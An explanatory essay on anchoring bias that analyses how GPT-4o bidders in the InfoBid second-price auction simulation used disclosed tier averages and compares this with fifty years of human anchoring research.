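# Anchoring on disclosed reference values in language-model decisions: evidence from bidding and comparison with human judgement

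## Reference values, anchors and the second-price auction

In psychology, anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a number they have just seen. Someone who has been thinking about a high number tends to guess higher than someone who has been thinking about a low one, and this can happen even when the number has nothing to do with the question. Researchers now look for the same effect in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

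Yin (2025) reported what looks like a case of anchoring in *InfoBid*, an auction simulation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o plays every bidder. In one auction, a bidder was not given its own value for the item. The auctioneer told it only that its value was in the high group and that values in that group averaged 0.6657625810811798, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o estimated its value at around the average and then bid exactly that figure. Yin attributed this kind of behaviour to the anchoring effect.

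The bid may reflect a correct inference rather than a bias. The number was a true average for a group that included the bidder, and a bidder who knows little else about its own value has good reason to guess near it. The bid alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Copying all sixteen decimals looks mechanical, but it is correct if the group average is the best available estimate, and rounding to 0.67 would then be very slightly worse.

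### Numbers that inform and numbers that do not

A reference value is any number that a decision-maker sees before making an estimate or a choice, such as an average, a price or a forecast. Chapman and Johnson (2000), in *Incorporating the Irrelevant*, give the example of a supermarket sign limiting each customer to 12 cans of tomato soup. The 12 is a reference value for a shopper deciding how many cans to buy, whether or not it affects the decision. This matters for research because an experimenter has to be able to identify the reference value before finding out whether it had any influence.

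An uninformative anchor is a reference value that carries no evidence about the quantity in question. Chapman and Johnson (1999), in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, recount a demonstration in which people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, then considered whether Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe before or after that year. People's guesses followed their phone numbers, even though the numbers had no bearing on the correct answer (451).

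An informative reference, by contrast, is evidence about the quantity. Chapman and Johnson imagine someone who is pricing an inherited antique chair and remembers a very similar one, in slightly better condition, at a local dealer's. Starting from the dealer's price and taking something off for condition is sensible. But suppose the dealer's chair cost thousands more because it bore its designer's signature. Its price is still some evidence of what old chairs are worth, but an heir who starts from it and takes too little off for the missing signature will end up much too high. An informative number can therefore also mislead, when someone is right to use it but gives it too much weight.

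Researchers disagree about whether the asking price of a house is an informative anchor. Chapman and Johnson hold that it should be irrelevant to an appraisal of the house's value, while Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in *Anchoring effect*, use the same experiment on house prices as their example of a clearly informative anchor. The second view seems closer to the truth, since sellers usually base an asking price partly on what houses sell for. But a number's value as evidence depends on what else a person already knows, so an appraiser who has toured the house and studied comparable sales has less to learn from the asking price than a passer-by does.

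The phrase "anchoring effect" causes trouble here because it has a strict meaning and a broad one. Chapman and Johnson use it strictly, for an influence that leaves the final judgement "too close to the anchor". The classic account, Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), is closer to the strict meaning. It describes people starting from an initial value, adjusting too little, and producing estimates "biased toward the initial values". Mussweiler and colleagues define anchoring more broadly, as "the assimilation of a numeric judgement to a previously considered standard", where assimilation means movement toward that standard. *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?*, a 2025 survey of scientists judging papers they had cited, uses this definition word for word.

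The difference between the broad and strict definitions matters mainly when the reference value is informative. An uninformative anchor, such as a phone number, warrants no movement, so any movement toward it is too much. But suppose a woman thinks her car would sell for £8,000, and a friend who knows just as much about cars independently estimates £10,000. It is reasonable for her to split the difference and settle on £9,000. The broad definition counts this as anchoring because she moved toward the number she heard, but the strict definition does not. If she settles on £9,800 instead, she has moved £800 further than her friend's opinion justifies, so the strict definition applies too. Below, "anchoring effect" means a larger shift toward a reference value than its information warrants, except where a source's broader usage is flagged.

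Psychologists mostly avoid this difficulty by choosing uninformative anchors. Chapman and Johnson give two reasons for doing so. The influence of an uninformative number is hard to defend as a rational use of evidence, and choosing such a number guards against the possibility that people use it because they assume the experimenter had a reason for mentioning it. InfoBid lacks both safeguards, because its auctioneer truthfully tells each bidder the average for its own group, and a bidder that ignored this average would be discarding information. The effect is therefore anchoring in the strict sense only if the average moved the bid further than its information justified.

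Mussweiler and colleagues point out that the term "anchoring", even when used correctly, describes the direction in which a judgement moves and not the process that moves it.

### How a language model bids

A language-model agent is a large language model prompted to make decisions, such as bids, from the information it is given. The prompt is the text that goes in. In auction simulations an ordinary computer program does all the work apart from the deciding, and the procedure that Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, set out is fairly typical:

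1. The program draws a value for each bidder at random.
2. It writes a separate prompt for each bidder, containing the auction rules and that bidder's own value, and sends each prompt to the model on its own, so that no bidder sees another's information.
3. The model replies in a fixed format, and the program picks the bid out of the reply.
4. The program finds the winner, works out the price and computes each bidder's profit.

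The prompts also tell every bidder to maximise expected profit. This copies laboratory auctions, which pay human subjects more the better they do. In the basic version, each auction has new values and the model sees no record of earlier results, so it cannot learn from its losses.

InfoBid works in much the same way, except that the auctioneer may withhold a bidder's value and send a hint instead. Yin instructed the model to return a bid, an estimate of its own value and a brief explanation. The estimate is useful because a bid reflects both what the bidder believes and how it decides to act on that belief. With both figures, a researcher can examine the belief and the decision separately.

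GPT-4o's explanation of its bid in the InfoBid case deserves more suspicion, because a model can produce a good explanation for a number it arrived at in some other way. GPT-4o wrote that it estimated its value to be around the average, that the best strategy in this kind of auction is to bid one's true value, and that it was therefore bidding the average. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, had model bidders write a short plan before each bid, but they do not treat the plan as a complete record of the model's computation. Their results support this caution, since some changes to the prompt brought bids closer to the best strategy without a matching gain in the strategic understanding expressed in the plans. A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so a plan written before the bid can shape it. Yin's instructions list the bid before the estimate and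 the explanation, and if GPT-4o filled in its answer in that order, the explanation came too late to influence the bid.

### Why bidding one's value is best

In a second-price auction, each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. William Vickrey analysed this auction in 1961 for the case of private values, meaning that bidders' values are entirely independent of one another (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2020). The Academy's example is a charity auction for dinner with a celebrity, where what the dinner is worth to one bidder does not depend on what others would pay. Values for an oil field would not be private, because a rival's high bid might reflect a better survey of how much oil it holds.

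Suppose a bidder knows that the item is worth 0.7 to her. She gains 0.7 minus the price if she wins and nothing if she loses. Only the highest rival bid matters to her, because she has to beat it to win and it sets the price she then pays. The table shows her profit from three possible bids when the highest rival bid is 0.6 and when it is 0.8.

| Her bid | Highest rival bid 0.6 | Highest rival bid 0.8 |
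|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Loses: 0 | Loses: 0 |
| 0.7 (her value) | Wins, pays 0.6: gains 0.1 | Loses: 0 |
| 0.9 | Wins, pays 0.6: gains 0.1 | Wins, pays 0.8: loses 0.1 |

If the bidder raises her bid from 0.7 to 0.9, nothing changes against a rival bid of 0.6, because she was already winning and the price stays the same. Against a rival bid of 0.8, she now wins but pays more than the item is worth to her. Lowering her bid to 0.5 does not reduce the price of the item. Against 0.6 she loses an auction she would have won at a profit, and against 0.8 she loses either way.

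The argument holds for any numbers. Suppose her value is *v*, her bid is *b* and the highest rival bid is *r*. Bidding *b* instead of *v* changes the result only when *r* falls between them. If *b* is above *v*, she then wins the auction but pays *r* − *v* more than the item is worth to her. If *b* is below *v*, she then misses a gain of *v* − *r*. No bid does better than *v*, whatever the rivals do, so economists call bidding *v* a dominant strategy.

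The same point is easier to see in an open auction with a rising price. The bidder should stay in while the price is below 0.7, because winning would still be a bargain, and drop out when it reaches 0.7. Submitting a sealed bid of 0.7 is like telling someone else to do this for her.

However, overbidding can cost much more than underbidding by the same amount. Consider our bidder, whose value is 0.7, facing nine rivals who each bid their value, with those values spread evenly between 0 and 1. (InfoBid also has ten bidders and draws their values in this way.) The highest rival bid falls between 0.7 and 0.9 about 35 per cent of the time, and bidding 0.9 costs her about 0.045 per auction on average. It falls between 0.5 and 0.7 only about 4 per cent of the time, and bidding 0.5 costs her a little over 0.002 on average. The overbid is therefore about nineteen times as expensive, and a bidder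 in this setting could keep underbidding for a long time and barely notice the loss.

### What the auction lets a researcher measure

A second-price auction with known private values has an agreed right answer against which to check a bid, which most decisions lack. As Zhu and colleagues stress, that answer does not depend on guesses about what the other bidders will do. The more familiar first-price auction, in which winners pay their own bids, is less convenient because a bidder must bid below her value to make any profit, and how far below depends on the competition. With ten bidders and evenly spread values, the standard theory predicts that someone with a value of 0.7 will bid 0.63, but only if her rivals follow the same rule and nobody minds risk. If a model with that value bid 0.6, the bid could be a mistake, or it could reflect a different but defensible assumption about its rivals.

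When the correct bid equals the bidder's value, the error is the bid minus the value. If the value is 0.7, a bid of 0.9 is 0.2 too high and a bid of 0.5 is 0.2 too low. Averaging these signed errors shows whether bidders tend to overbid or underbid, but here the average is zero even though both bids are wrong. Researchers therefore also average the absolute errors. Shah and colleagues divide that average by the average correct bid, which allows comparisons between auctions with different scales. For these two bids, the result is 0.2 divided by 0.7, or about 29 per cent.

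All of this assumes that the bidder knows her value. The bidder in the InfoBid case, GPT-4o, did not, so it had to estimate the value from the auctioneer's hint before choosing a bid. Auction theory provides a benchmark for choosing the bid given the estimate. GPT-4o met that benchmark by bidding its stated estimate, so any bias was in the estimate itself.

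## The InfoBid experiment

Yin built InfoBid to study a problem in online advertising. When someone opens a web page, the publisher can auction the advertising space on the spot, and it often knows more about the viewer than the advertisers do. For example, a shoe company might bid to show an advert to someone who has spent the morning reading about marathon training. That viewer is worth a lot to the company, but it won't know that unless the publisher tells it. Similarly, InfoBid's bidders don't know what the item is worth to them unless the auctioneer reveals it.

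The publisher has to decide how much to tell advertisers. According to Yin, telling them more helps the space go to whoever values it most, but it can also reduce the publisher's revenue by removing uncertainty among competing advertisers. InfoBid lets a researcher vary what the auctioneer reveals and see how this affects bids, revenue and welfare, which here means the value of the item to whoever wins it. The study was not about anchoring, and Yin's abstract does not mention it.

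### Ten bidders and four kinds of hint

In each round, ten GPT-4o bidders compete for one item in a second-price auction, with values drawn evenly from 0 to 1. Yin ran 100 rounds (1,000 bids) of each configuration with the model's temperature set to 0. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of each next word or word piece is. At 0, the model should always pick the most likely one.

Some configurations use a threshold, which Yin set at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. Bidders with values above it are in the high tier, and the rest are in the low tier. A bidder can then receive one of several kinds of hint:

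- Under full disclosure, the auctioneer tells the bidder its exact value.
- With tier-only information, the auctioneer tells the bidder that its value is in the high tier, or in the low tier, and gives no number.
- With the tier average added, the auctioneer names the tier and also gives the average of the true values in it.
- Under random pooling, chance decides which bidders the auctioneer pools, so being in the pool is no evidence that a bidder's value is high or low. Someone who knows nothing more than that can do no better than guess 0.5, the middle of the range.

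Yin does not state the threshold in any of the prompts. This matters for the tier-only bidders because "high" means something different at each threshold. At a threshold of 0.2, most bidders are in the high tier, including some with quite low values, while at 0.8 only the top fifth of the range counts as high. The table compares what a high-tier bidder would expect if it knew the threshold with what GPT-4o estimated from the label alone.

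| Threshold | Bidders in the high tier, on average | Average value in the high tier | GPT-4o's estimate from the label alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 | 0.6 | about 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 0.7 | about 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.8 | about 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.9 | about 0.75 |

### What GPT-4o bid

Under full disclosure and random pooling, every bid equalled the bidder's estimate of its value. GPT-4o therefore always played the best strategy for bidders who knew their values.

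Shah and colleagues also gave GPT-4o its exact value in a second-price auction, but only 28 per cent of its bids came within 2 per cent of that value, and its average bid was well below it. The two studies used different prompts, and possibly different versions of GPT-4o, so the perfect record in InfoBid is probably due partly to the set-up and partly to the model's understanding of auctions.

With tier-only information, high-tier bidders tended to bid less than they thought the item was worth to them, and low-tier bidders tended to bid more. Both are mistakes, even for a bidder who is unsure of its value. A winning bidder gains, on average, its expected value minus the price, so the argument for bidding one's value also applies to bidding one's expected value. Bergemann, Heumann and colleagues (2022) use this in *Optimal Information Disclosure in Classic Auctions* to work out how bidders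 with partial information will behave.

When the auctioneer added the tier average, both the underbidding and the overbidding shrank. This may be because a bidder who sees only a label has to come up with both an estimate and a bid, and nothing in the prompt links the two. A bidder who also sees the average can use it for both.

GPT-4o's estimate stayed at about 0.75 when the threshold changed, but the model had no way of knowing about the change, so this doesn't show a failure to adjust. GPT-4o seems to have taken "high" to mean "above 0.5", since 0.75 is the midpoint of the upper half of the scale. That is a reasonable guess for anyone who hasn't seen the threshold. On average, the estimate was about 0.15 too high when the threshold was 0.2 and about 0.15 too low when it was 0.8.

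A related problem is that the high-tier bids made without the average, about 2,000 across the four thresholds, are closer to one observation repeated many times than to 2,000 separate observations. These bidders receive essentially the same prompt in every round and at every threshold, and the model is set to give its likeliest answer. The replies may not be identical. According to *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), small differences in how hardware handles decimal arithmetic can lead the model to choose a different word even at temperature 0, and the effect can grow as the reply goes on. But a slightly different wording of the label might have produced a different pattern of underbidding, and repeating the same prompt cannot rule that out.

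The results with the average are better supported, because the average changes from round to round. But all the bidders in a tier see the same average, so each round supplies at most one new prompt per tier, however many bidders there are.

### Two bidders and their averages

Yin quotes several of GPT-4o's explanations for its bids, two of which are directly relevant to anchoring. One is from the high-tier bidder described earlier, which used its tier average, about 0.666, as both its estimate and its bid.

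Since high-tier bidders who saw no average estimated about 0.75, the average seems to have lowered this bidder's estimate by about 0.08. The threshold in that round cannot have been 0.8, because every value in the tier, and therefore the average, would then have been above 0.8. The threshold was most likely 0.2 or 0.4, and in either case the change brought the estimate closer to the typical value in the high tier. The disclosed average therefore influenced the estimate, but may well have improved it.

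The other bidder, also in the high tier, is more puzzling. It was shown an average of 0.6610 and estimated its value at about 0.7, yet it bid the average. If 0.7 was its real estimate, it should have bid 0.7.

The mistake could have reduced the bidder's expected gain in this auction. The other bidders in its tier had seen the same average, and they had probably bid the same amount, since the same model was answering nearly the same prompt. If so, the bidder tied with them by bidding the average, whereas a bid of 0.7 would have beaten them all at a price of 0.6610, for an expected gain of about 0.04.

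This second case looks like better evidence of anchoring than the first. Correct reasoning about one's value can lead a bidder to adopt the average as an estimate, but it cannot justify bidding the average while believing that the item is worth more. The average seems to have influenced the bid more than the estimate.

However, 0.6610 rounded to one decimal place is 0.7, so GPT-4o may have copied the average into its bid and then rounded the same figure to give its estimate. In that case, the gap between the estimate and the bid is due only to rounding. A single record isn't enough to tell whether this happened. Several cases in which the estimate was, say, 0.75 and the bid was still the average would be much harder to explain by rounding.

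### Anchoring and social comparison

Yin attributes the pull of the average to anchoring, which is clearly right in the broad sense of the term but has not yet been established in the strict sense.

Yin also appeals to social comparison, people's tendency to judge themselves against others. Some evidence from human studies suggests that it affects bidding. Van den Bos, Golka and colleagues (2013) had people compete in an auction in which they knowingly lost money to win, as reported in *Pyrrhic victories*. Subjects overbid more when members of a rival group took part. How much a person was willing to lose was related to how they felt about comparisons with others, not to how they felt about the money.

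A concern for status explains only half of the tier-only pattern. A tier label ranks a bidder against its rivals, and a person who has just learned that they are in the low group might well bid more to make up for it. It is harder to see why the same concern would make high-tier bidders bid less than they think the item is worth. The result that van den Bos and colleagues found in people also depended on how those people felt about the comparison, and InfoBid has no counterpart to those feelings.

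More simply, both halves of the result show GPT-4o's bids drifting toward the middle of the scale when it had only a vague label to go on, down from a high estimate and up from a low one. A cautious bidder that distrusted its own guess might do the same without considering its rivals. InfoBid could have tested this by telling bidders "your value is high" without mentioning a group. If they still underbid, social comparison would not be the reason.

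### Revenue and welfare

Yin plots revenue and welfare without giving tables, so the patterns are easier to compare with theory than the amounts. Welfare is simpler to explain than revenue. Under full disclosure, every bidder bids its exact value and the bidder with the highest value always wins, so no other condition can produce higher welfare. Withholding values lowers welfare because bidders with the same hint tend to make the same bid, and the item can go to any of them.

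A publisher can sometimes earn more revenue by revealing less. Suppose that two bidders have values of 0.95 and 0.83 and that everyone else is below 0.8. Under full disclosure, the first bidder wins and pays 0.83. Suppose instead that the publisher tells these two only that they are in the high tier and that the tier averages 0.89. If both bid 0.89, one of them wins at random and pays 0.89. The publisher gains 0.06, but welfare falls by the same amount on average because the item goes to the bidder who values it less half the time.

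Bergemann and colleagues found that the seller does best by revealing low values exactly and pooling high ones, telling those bidders only that they are above a threshold. Low-value bidders already compete closely, so the seller has little to gain by hiding anything from them. A high-value bidder often faces weak competition and wins at a price well below their value, and pooling narrows that gap. The pool should be neither too large nor too small. If eight of the ten bidders were in it, they would all bid about 0.6, which is usually less than the second-highest of ten values. If only one bidder were in it, nobody would push up the price.

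The right size is about two bidders, whatever the distribution of values. With ten bidders and evenly spread values, the best threshold is therefore roughly 0.81, almost equal to the highest of the four thresholds that InfoBid uses. Yin reports that the revenue results agree with this theory.

That agreement raises a problem for the anchoring explanation. The theory assumes that bidders in a pool bid its expected value, because this is the best they can do with what they know. GPT-4o does nearly the same when it bids the tier average, which is partly why revenue matches the prediction. The revenue analysis therefore treats as sound reasoning the same bids that the psychological analysis treats as a human-like bias. Both descriptions could be true, since a biased bidder may arrive at the right number by luck, but the revenue results give no reason to prefer the bias explanation.

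### What the design leaves out

The most basic omission is a count of how often estimates moved to the average. Yin reports "numerous instances" but gives neither their number nor the total number of cases. The averages run to about sixteen decimals, so a bid that matches one exactly is almost certainly a copy, and a short program could find every such bid in the records. The count would show whether GPT-4o copied the average in a tenth of cases or in nearly all of them, and whether it did so equally often in both tiers.

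InfoBid also has no condition with an arbitrary number. Yin could have shown some high-tier bidders a random figure between 0 and 1, told them that it was random, and checked whether their estimates moved toward it. Consistent movement would have been anchoring in the strict sense. Without such a condition, we cannot tell how much the average influenced bidders because it was an average and how much because it was the only precise number in the prompt.

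The gap that most hinders a verdict on anchoring is that the bidders who see an average also have no private signal, meaning evidence about their own value that nobody else sees. If the shoe company's sales records suggested that the viewer was worth about 0.9 while the tier average was 0.67, a sensible company would settle on a figure between the two, depending on how good its records were. If it bid 0.67 anyway, it would be ignoring its own evidence, and it would be hard to deny that it was anchoring. In InfoBid the bidder has only the label and the average, so a bidder that copies the average without thinking and one that reasons carefully can make the same bid.

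The study also tested only one model, and models can respond to the same disclosure in opposite ways. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) varied what ten newer models knew about one another in three kinds of market. In one, a trading game, disclosing exact values instead of rankings raised the total gains of Claude Sonnet 5 agents and lowered those of GPT-6 Sol agents. None of the conditions included a group average, so the results do not show whether newer models would copy one.

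Yin's experiment may no longer be possible to repeat exactly. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 (*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*) but kept it available to developers. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page then listed the original May 2024 version for shutdown on 23 October 2026. Yin does not say which version of GPT-4o played the bidders.

The InfoBid experiment had no human participants. Yin hopes it will encourage researchers to use language models as stand-ins for human bidders, and describes the results as in line with theories of social learning. But the resemblance to human behaviour is based on a comparison with other researchers' experiments, which used different tasks and often very different kinds of numbers. Having a few dozen people bid with the same labels and averages would have provided a direct comparison.

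## Anchoring in human judgement

Psychologists have run anchoring experiments on people for about fifty years, and the findings depend heavily on the task. When people guess at facts, their answers reliably move toward a number they have just considered. It is much less clear that an arbitrary number changes what people will pay for something.

### The wheel of fortune

In the most famous anchoring experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune numbered 0 to 100 in front of participants and asked them whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on. The participants then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 per cent for people who saw a 10 and 45 per cent for people who saw a 65.

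Tversky and Kahneman had rigged the wheel to stop only at 10 or 65. Their 1974 article omits this detail, but LitCharts' guide to Kahneman's later book, *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, includes it. The rigging doesn't undermine the result, because participants had every reason to think the number was random. It also put many people in each group instead of scattering them across a hundred different numbers.

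In another of their experiments, the anchor came from the participants' own arithmetic. High-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. Five seconds is too short to finish the multiplication, so the students presumably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed from there. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending one. The correct answer is 40,320.

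This is a good example of anchoring, in the strict sense, on an informative number. The partial product is informative because the full product must be larger, but both groups adjusted far too little from it. Even the higher median was less than 6 per cent of the right answer.

### Measuring how far people move

A gap of 20 percentage points between two groups is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart their anchors were. The anchoring index takes this into account:

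anchoring index = (median estimate with high anchor − median estimate with low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or about 0.36. The index is 0 if the anchors made no difference and 1 if the estimates ended up as far apart as the anchors, as they would if everyone repeated the number they saw.

Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) introduced the index in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, along with a systematic way to choose the anchors. A calibration group first answered the questions without seeing any anchors. The low and high anchors for each question were then set at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers. New participants judged whether the true value was above or below one of these anchors before giving their own estimates. The average index was about 0.49.

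One of their questions was about the length of the Mississippi River, with anchors of 70 and 2,000 miles. At the average index, the estimates of two groups given those anchors would differ by about 950 miles.

The index can also be read as the fraction of the way that each person moves towards the anchor. Suppose someone would have guessed *x* without an anchor and moves a fraction *w* of the way from *x* to the anchor *a*. The new estimate is (1 − *w*)*x* + *wa*. If people in both groups start from the same *x* and move by the same fraction, subtracting one group's estimate from the other's cancels *x* and leaves *w* times the distance between the anchors, so the index equals *w*. The wheel results are consistent with people starting at about 34 per cent and moving 36 per cent of the way to the number that came up.

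This fraction is the weight that people give to the reference value. The wheel's number is random and should get no weight, so the whole 0.36 is error. When a reference value is informative, some weight is justified and only the excess is error.

The calculation relies on the two anchors having equally strong effects, which may not be the case. Without a group that sees no anchor, an index of 0.4 could mean that both anchors had a moderate effect or that the high one accounted for nearly all of it.

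### How well the effect replicates

Many well-known findings in psychology have failed when other researchers repeated the experiments, but anchoring has done better than most. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014), often called the Many Labs project, reports repeated tests of 13 effects with 6,344 people in 36 separate samples. Ten effects replicated consistently, including anchoring, which was considerably larger than in the original research.

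The project used four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions. The table shows the mean answers in its public data and the index calculated from these means instead of medians.

| Question | Low anchor | Average estimate | High anchor | Average estimate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babies born per day in the US | 100 | 3,200 | 50,000 | 26,700 | 0.47 |
| Population of Chicago | 200,000 | 1.03 million | 5 million | 3.00 million | 0.41 |
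| Height of Mount Everest (feet) | 2,000 | 11,800 | 45,500 | 34,500 | 0.52 |
| San Francisco to New York (miles) | 1,500 | 2,850 | 6,000 | 3,990 | 0.25 |

The four indices average about 0.41, between 0.36 for the wheel and Jacowitz and Kahneman's 0.49. The distance question has the lowest index, perhaps because Americans know roughly how wide their country is.

Klein and colleagues changed the procedure by telling participants whether the true number was higher or lower than the anchor, instead of asking them. For example, they told participants that more than 100 babies are born each day, or that fewer than 50,000 are. These statements are true and therefore informative, so it might seem reasonable for people to use them.

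Taken literally, though, the statements should have pushed estimates in the opposite direction. If someone thinks the number of births could be anything up to 100,000, learning that it is below 50,000 rules out the top half of that range and should lower their estimate. Learning that it is above 100 should raise it slightly. The people who heard "fewer than 50,000" should therefore have given lower answers, but their answers were about eight times as high. The best defence of these answers is that people assumed the experimenters had picked a limit near the truth. That assumption would be sensible in ordinary conversation and may explain part of the effect here, but it is harder to apply to a wheel of fortune.

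The largest review of the evidence is Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis, which statistically combines earlier results. It covers 2,601 measured effects, 1,280 of which compare high anchors with low ones. The average effect was 0.825 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.765 to 0.884. If both groups' estimates follow bell curves, this means a random person from the high-anchor group would give a higher estimate than a random person from the low-anchor group about 72 per cent of the time.

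Published averages like this one are often too high, because studies that find no effect tend to go unpublished. Schley and Weingarten found extensive publication bias, but the effect was still large after they corrected for it. Such corrections rely partly on guesses about the unpublished studies. The Many Labs results are reassuring because that project reported its findings regardless of the outcome.

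About 94 per cent of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average of 0.825 isn't a good prediction for any particular experiment. We also can't compare it directly with an anchoring index, because it is a standardised effect, which measures the gap between groups against how much individual answers vary, while the index measures that gap against the gap between anchors. If people's answers varied very little, a very small index could go with a very large standardised effect.

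### What makes the effect stronger or weaker

Some of the variation depends on the kind of number people see. Schley and Weingarten report smaller effects, or none, when people don't have to compare the number with anything, when it measures something different from the quantity in question (such as a length in a question about weight), or when it is random. A visibly random number, like the one in the wheel experiment, gives the cleanest test of anchoring but seems to be one of the weaker ways to produce it.

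Anchors influence people less when they know more about the subject. An earlier version of the meta-analysis, *50 Years of Anchoring*, found this both in a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people and across the published studies. But people can be familiar with something without knowing the relevant number. *What have I just done?* found that anchors influenced people's judgements of their own recent behaviour as much as their judgements of other people's. People seldom count things as they do them, so their own experience may do little to counter the anchor.

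Even absurd anchors have some effect. People who first considered whether Mahatma Gandhi died before or after the age of 9 guessed on average that he died at 50, while those who considered the age of 140 guessed 67. The index is only 17/131, or 0.13. It is low partly because widely spaced anchors make the denominator bigger, and estimates can't spread as widely when everyone knows that people don't live to 140. A low index with extreme anchors is therefore weak evidence that people are resisting them. Jacowitz and Kahneman mostly avoided this problem by taking anchors from the answers of a calibration group. Mussweiler and colleagues similarly recommend that classroom demonstrations use anchors one standard deviation above and below the calibration group's average. They consider the effect so strong that 20 participants are enough if each answers several questions.

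The evidence on whether incentives reduce anchoring is mixed. Tversky and Kahneman found that paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Across the published literature, studies with incentives show smaller effects, but the preregistered experiment found no such difference. The experiment deserves more weight because studies that pay participants may also differ in other ways, such as using more obviously random anchors, and those differences could explain the smaller effects. Most people who anchor are probably already trying to get the answer right.

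Warning people about anchoring doesn't reliably prevent it either. In one experiment, people estimated the number of doctors in the local phone book after seeing an irrelevant number. Those who were warned that the number would contaminate their answers, and asked to correct for it, still gave higher estimates than people who had seen no number. This may be because a warning doesn't tell people how much to correct. Getting people to think of reasons why the anchor could be wrong seems to work better, and the preregistered experiment confirmed that some debiasing attempts reduce the effect.

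Professional expertise offers limited protection against anchoring. Irrelevant numbers shift legal experts' sentencing decisions, even when the case falls within their own field. In *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*, Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007) found that anchors had large effects on doctors' judgements of risk, and that holding the doctors accountable did not reduce these effects. However, the anchors did not change which treatments the doctors chose.

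Anchors may affect judgements more than choices because many choices depend only on whether an estimate crosses a threshold. A doctor who treats a dangerous condition whenever its probability exceeds 10 per cent will treat it at both 20 and 50 per cent, so an anchor can badly distort the estimate without changing the decision. In a second-price auction, by contrast, any error in the bidder's estimate directly changes the bid. Anchoring that would go unnoticed in many other decisions should therefore be visible in auctions, where it is also costly.

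Röseler, Weber and colleagues examined more than 50,000 anchored estimates in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* and concluded that existing measures of how susceptible a person is to anchoring are unreliable. If a measure gives the same person very different scores on different occasions, researchers can't use it to find out whether intelligence or personality affects susceptibility. Anchoring is a robust finding about groups, and we should be wary of descriptions of a typical anchoring-prone person.

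### Arbitrary numbers and prices

Unlike the height of Everest, what a bottle of wine is worth to someone depends on their tastes. If an arbitrary number can change the price people are willing to pay, that price may reveal much less about their preferences than economists usually assume.

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, tested this with 55 business students and six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a dollar price and said whether they would buy each product at that price. They then stated the most they would pay for each one. Some of these choices determined real sales. A random draw, rather than the student's stated maximum, set the price, so students did best by stating their true maximum, as in a second-price auction.

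Students with higher digits offered far more. Those in the top fifth would pay an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet more than 95 per cent valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. The students seemed to know which products they preferred without knowing what any of them was worth in dollars, hence the phrase "coherent arbitrariness".

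These results look less extreme when expressed as an anchoring index. If the digits were evenly spread, the anchors in the top and bottom fifths were about $80 apart on average. The gap of almost $40 for the keyboard then gives an index of 0.49, but the indices for the other five products range from 0.14 to 0.32. The average for all six is about 0.27, which is lower than in most of the factual experiments. Each fifth also contained only about eleven students, so a few unusual answers could have shifted its average considerably.

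*On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) repeated the procedure in a laboratory, and most of the effect disappeared. WTP (willingness to pay) is the most a buyer would give, and WTA (willingness to accept) is the least a seller would take. The researchers generated the random numbers by computer because some students in a pilot were uneasy about using their social security digits. The table compares what students in the two studies would pay for a cordless keyboard.

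| Student's number | Ariely and colleagues | Fudenberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $16.09 | $30.70 |
| Second fifth | $26.82 | $33.45 |
| Middle fifth | $29.27 | $32.33 |
| Fourth fifth | $34.55 | $33.37 |
| Highest fifth | $55.64 | $28.31 |

In the laboratory, the students with the highest numbers offered slightly less than those with the lowest. Offers for the other products in that experiment were not clearly related to the numbers either. In a separate experiment, 79 students stated selling prices instead, and the correlation with the random number was statistically significant for only one of six products. In another, 108 students priced simple lotteries, such as a 50 per cent chance of $100, and showed no anchoring. Fudenberg and colleagues concluded that anchoring is real but small. They noted that, in the first selling experiment, students with the highest numbers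 asked for more than those with the lowest for every product, though most of the differences were too small to be statistically convincing.

Ariely and colleagues had also tested valuations of an unpleasant experience. In their second experiment, 132 people listened to a high-pitched scream through headphones. Some were then asked whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the payments they would require for similar sounds. The averages were 40 cents after the low anchor, 60 cents after the high one and 44 cents with no anchor. The index is 0.49, but most of the difference came from the high anchor, so the index does not mean that people moved about halfway to each anchor. The high-anchor group's average was above 50 cents, perhaps partly because some of the sounds they priced were longer than the sample.

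Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated this experiment with 116 people and found a weaker effect. Valuations in the high-anchor group were 1.29 times those in the low-anchor group, compared with about 1.5 times in the original. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, but with 116 people a real effect of moderate size could easily fail to reach significance, so this is not strong evidence that the effect is absent.

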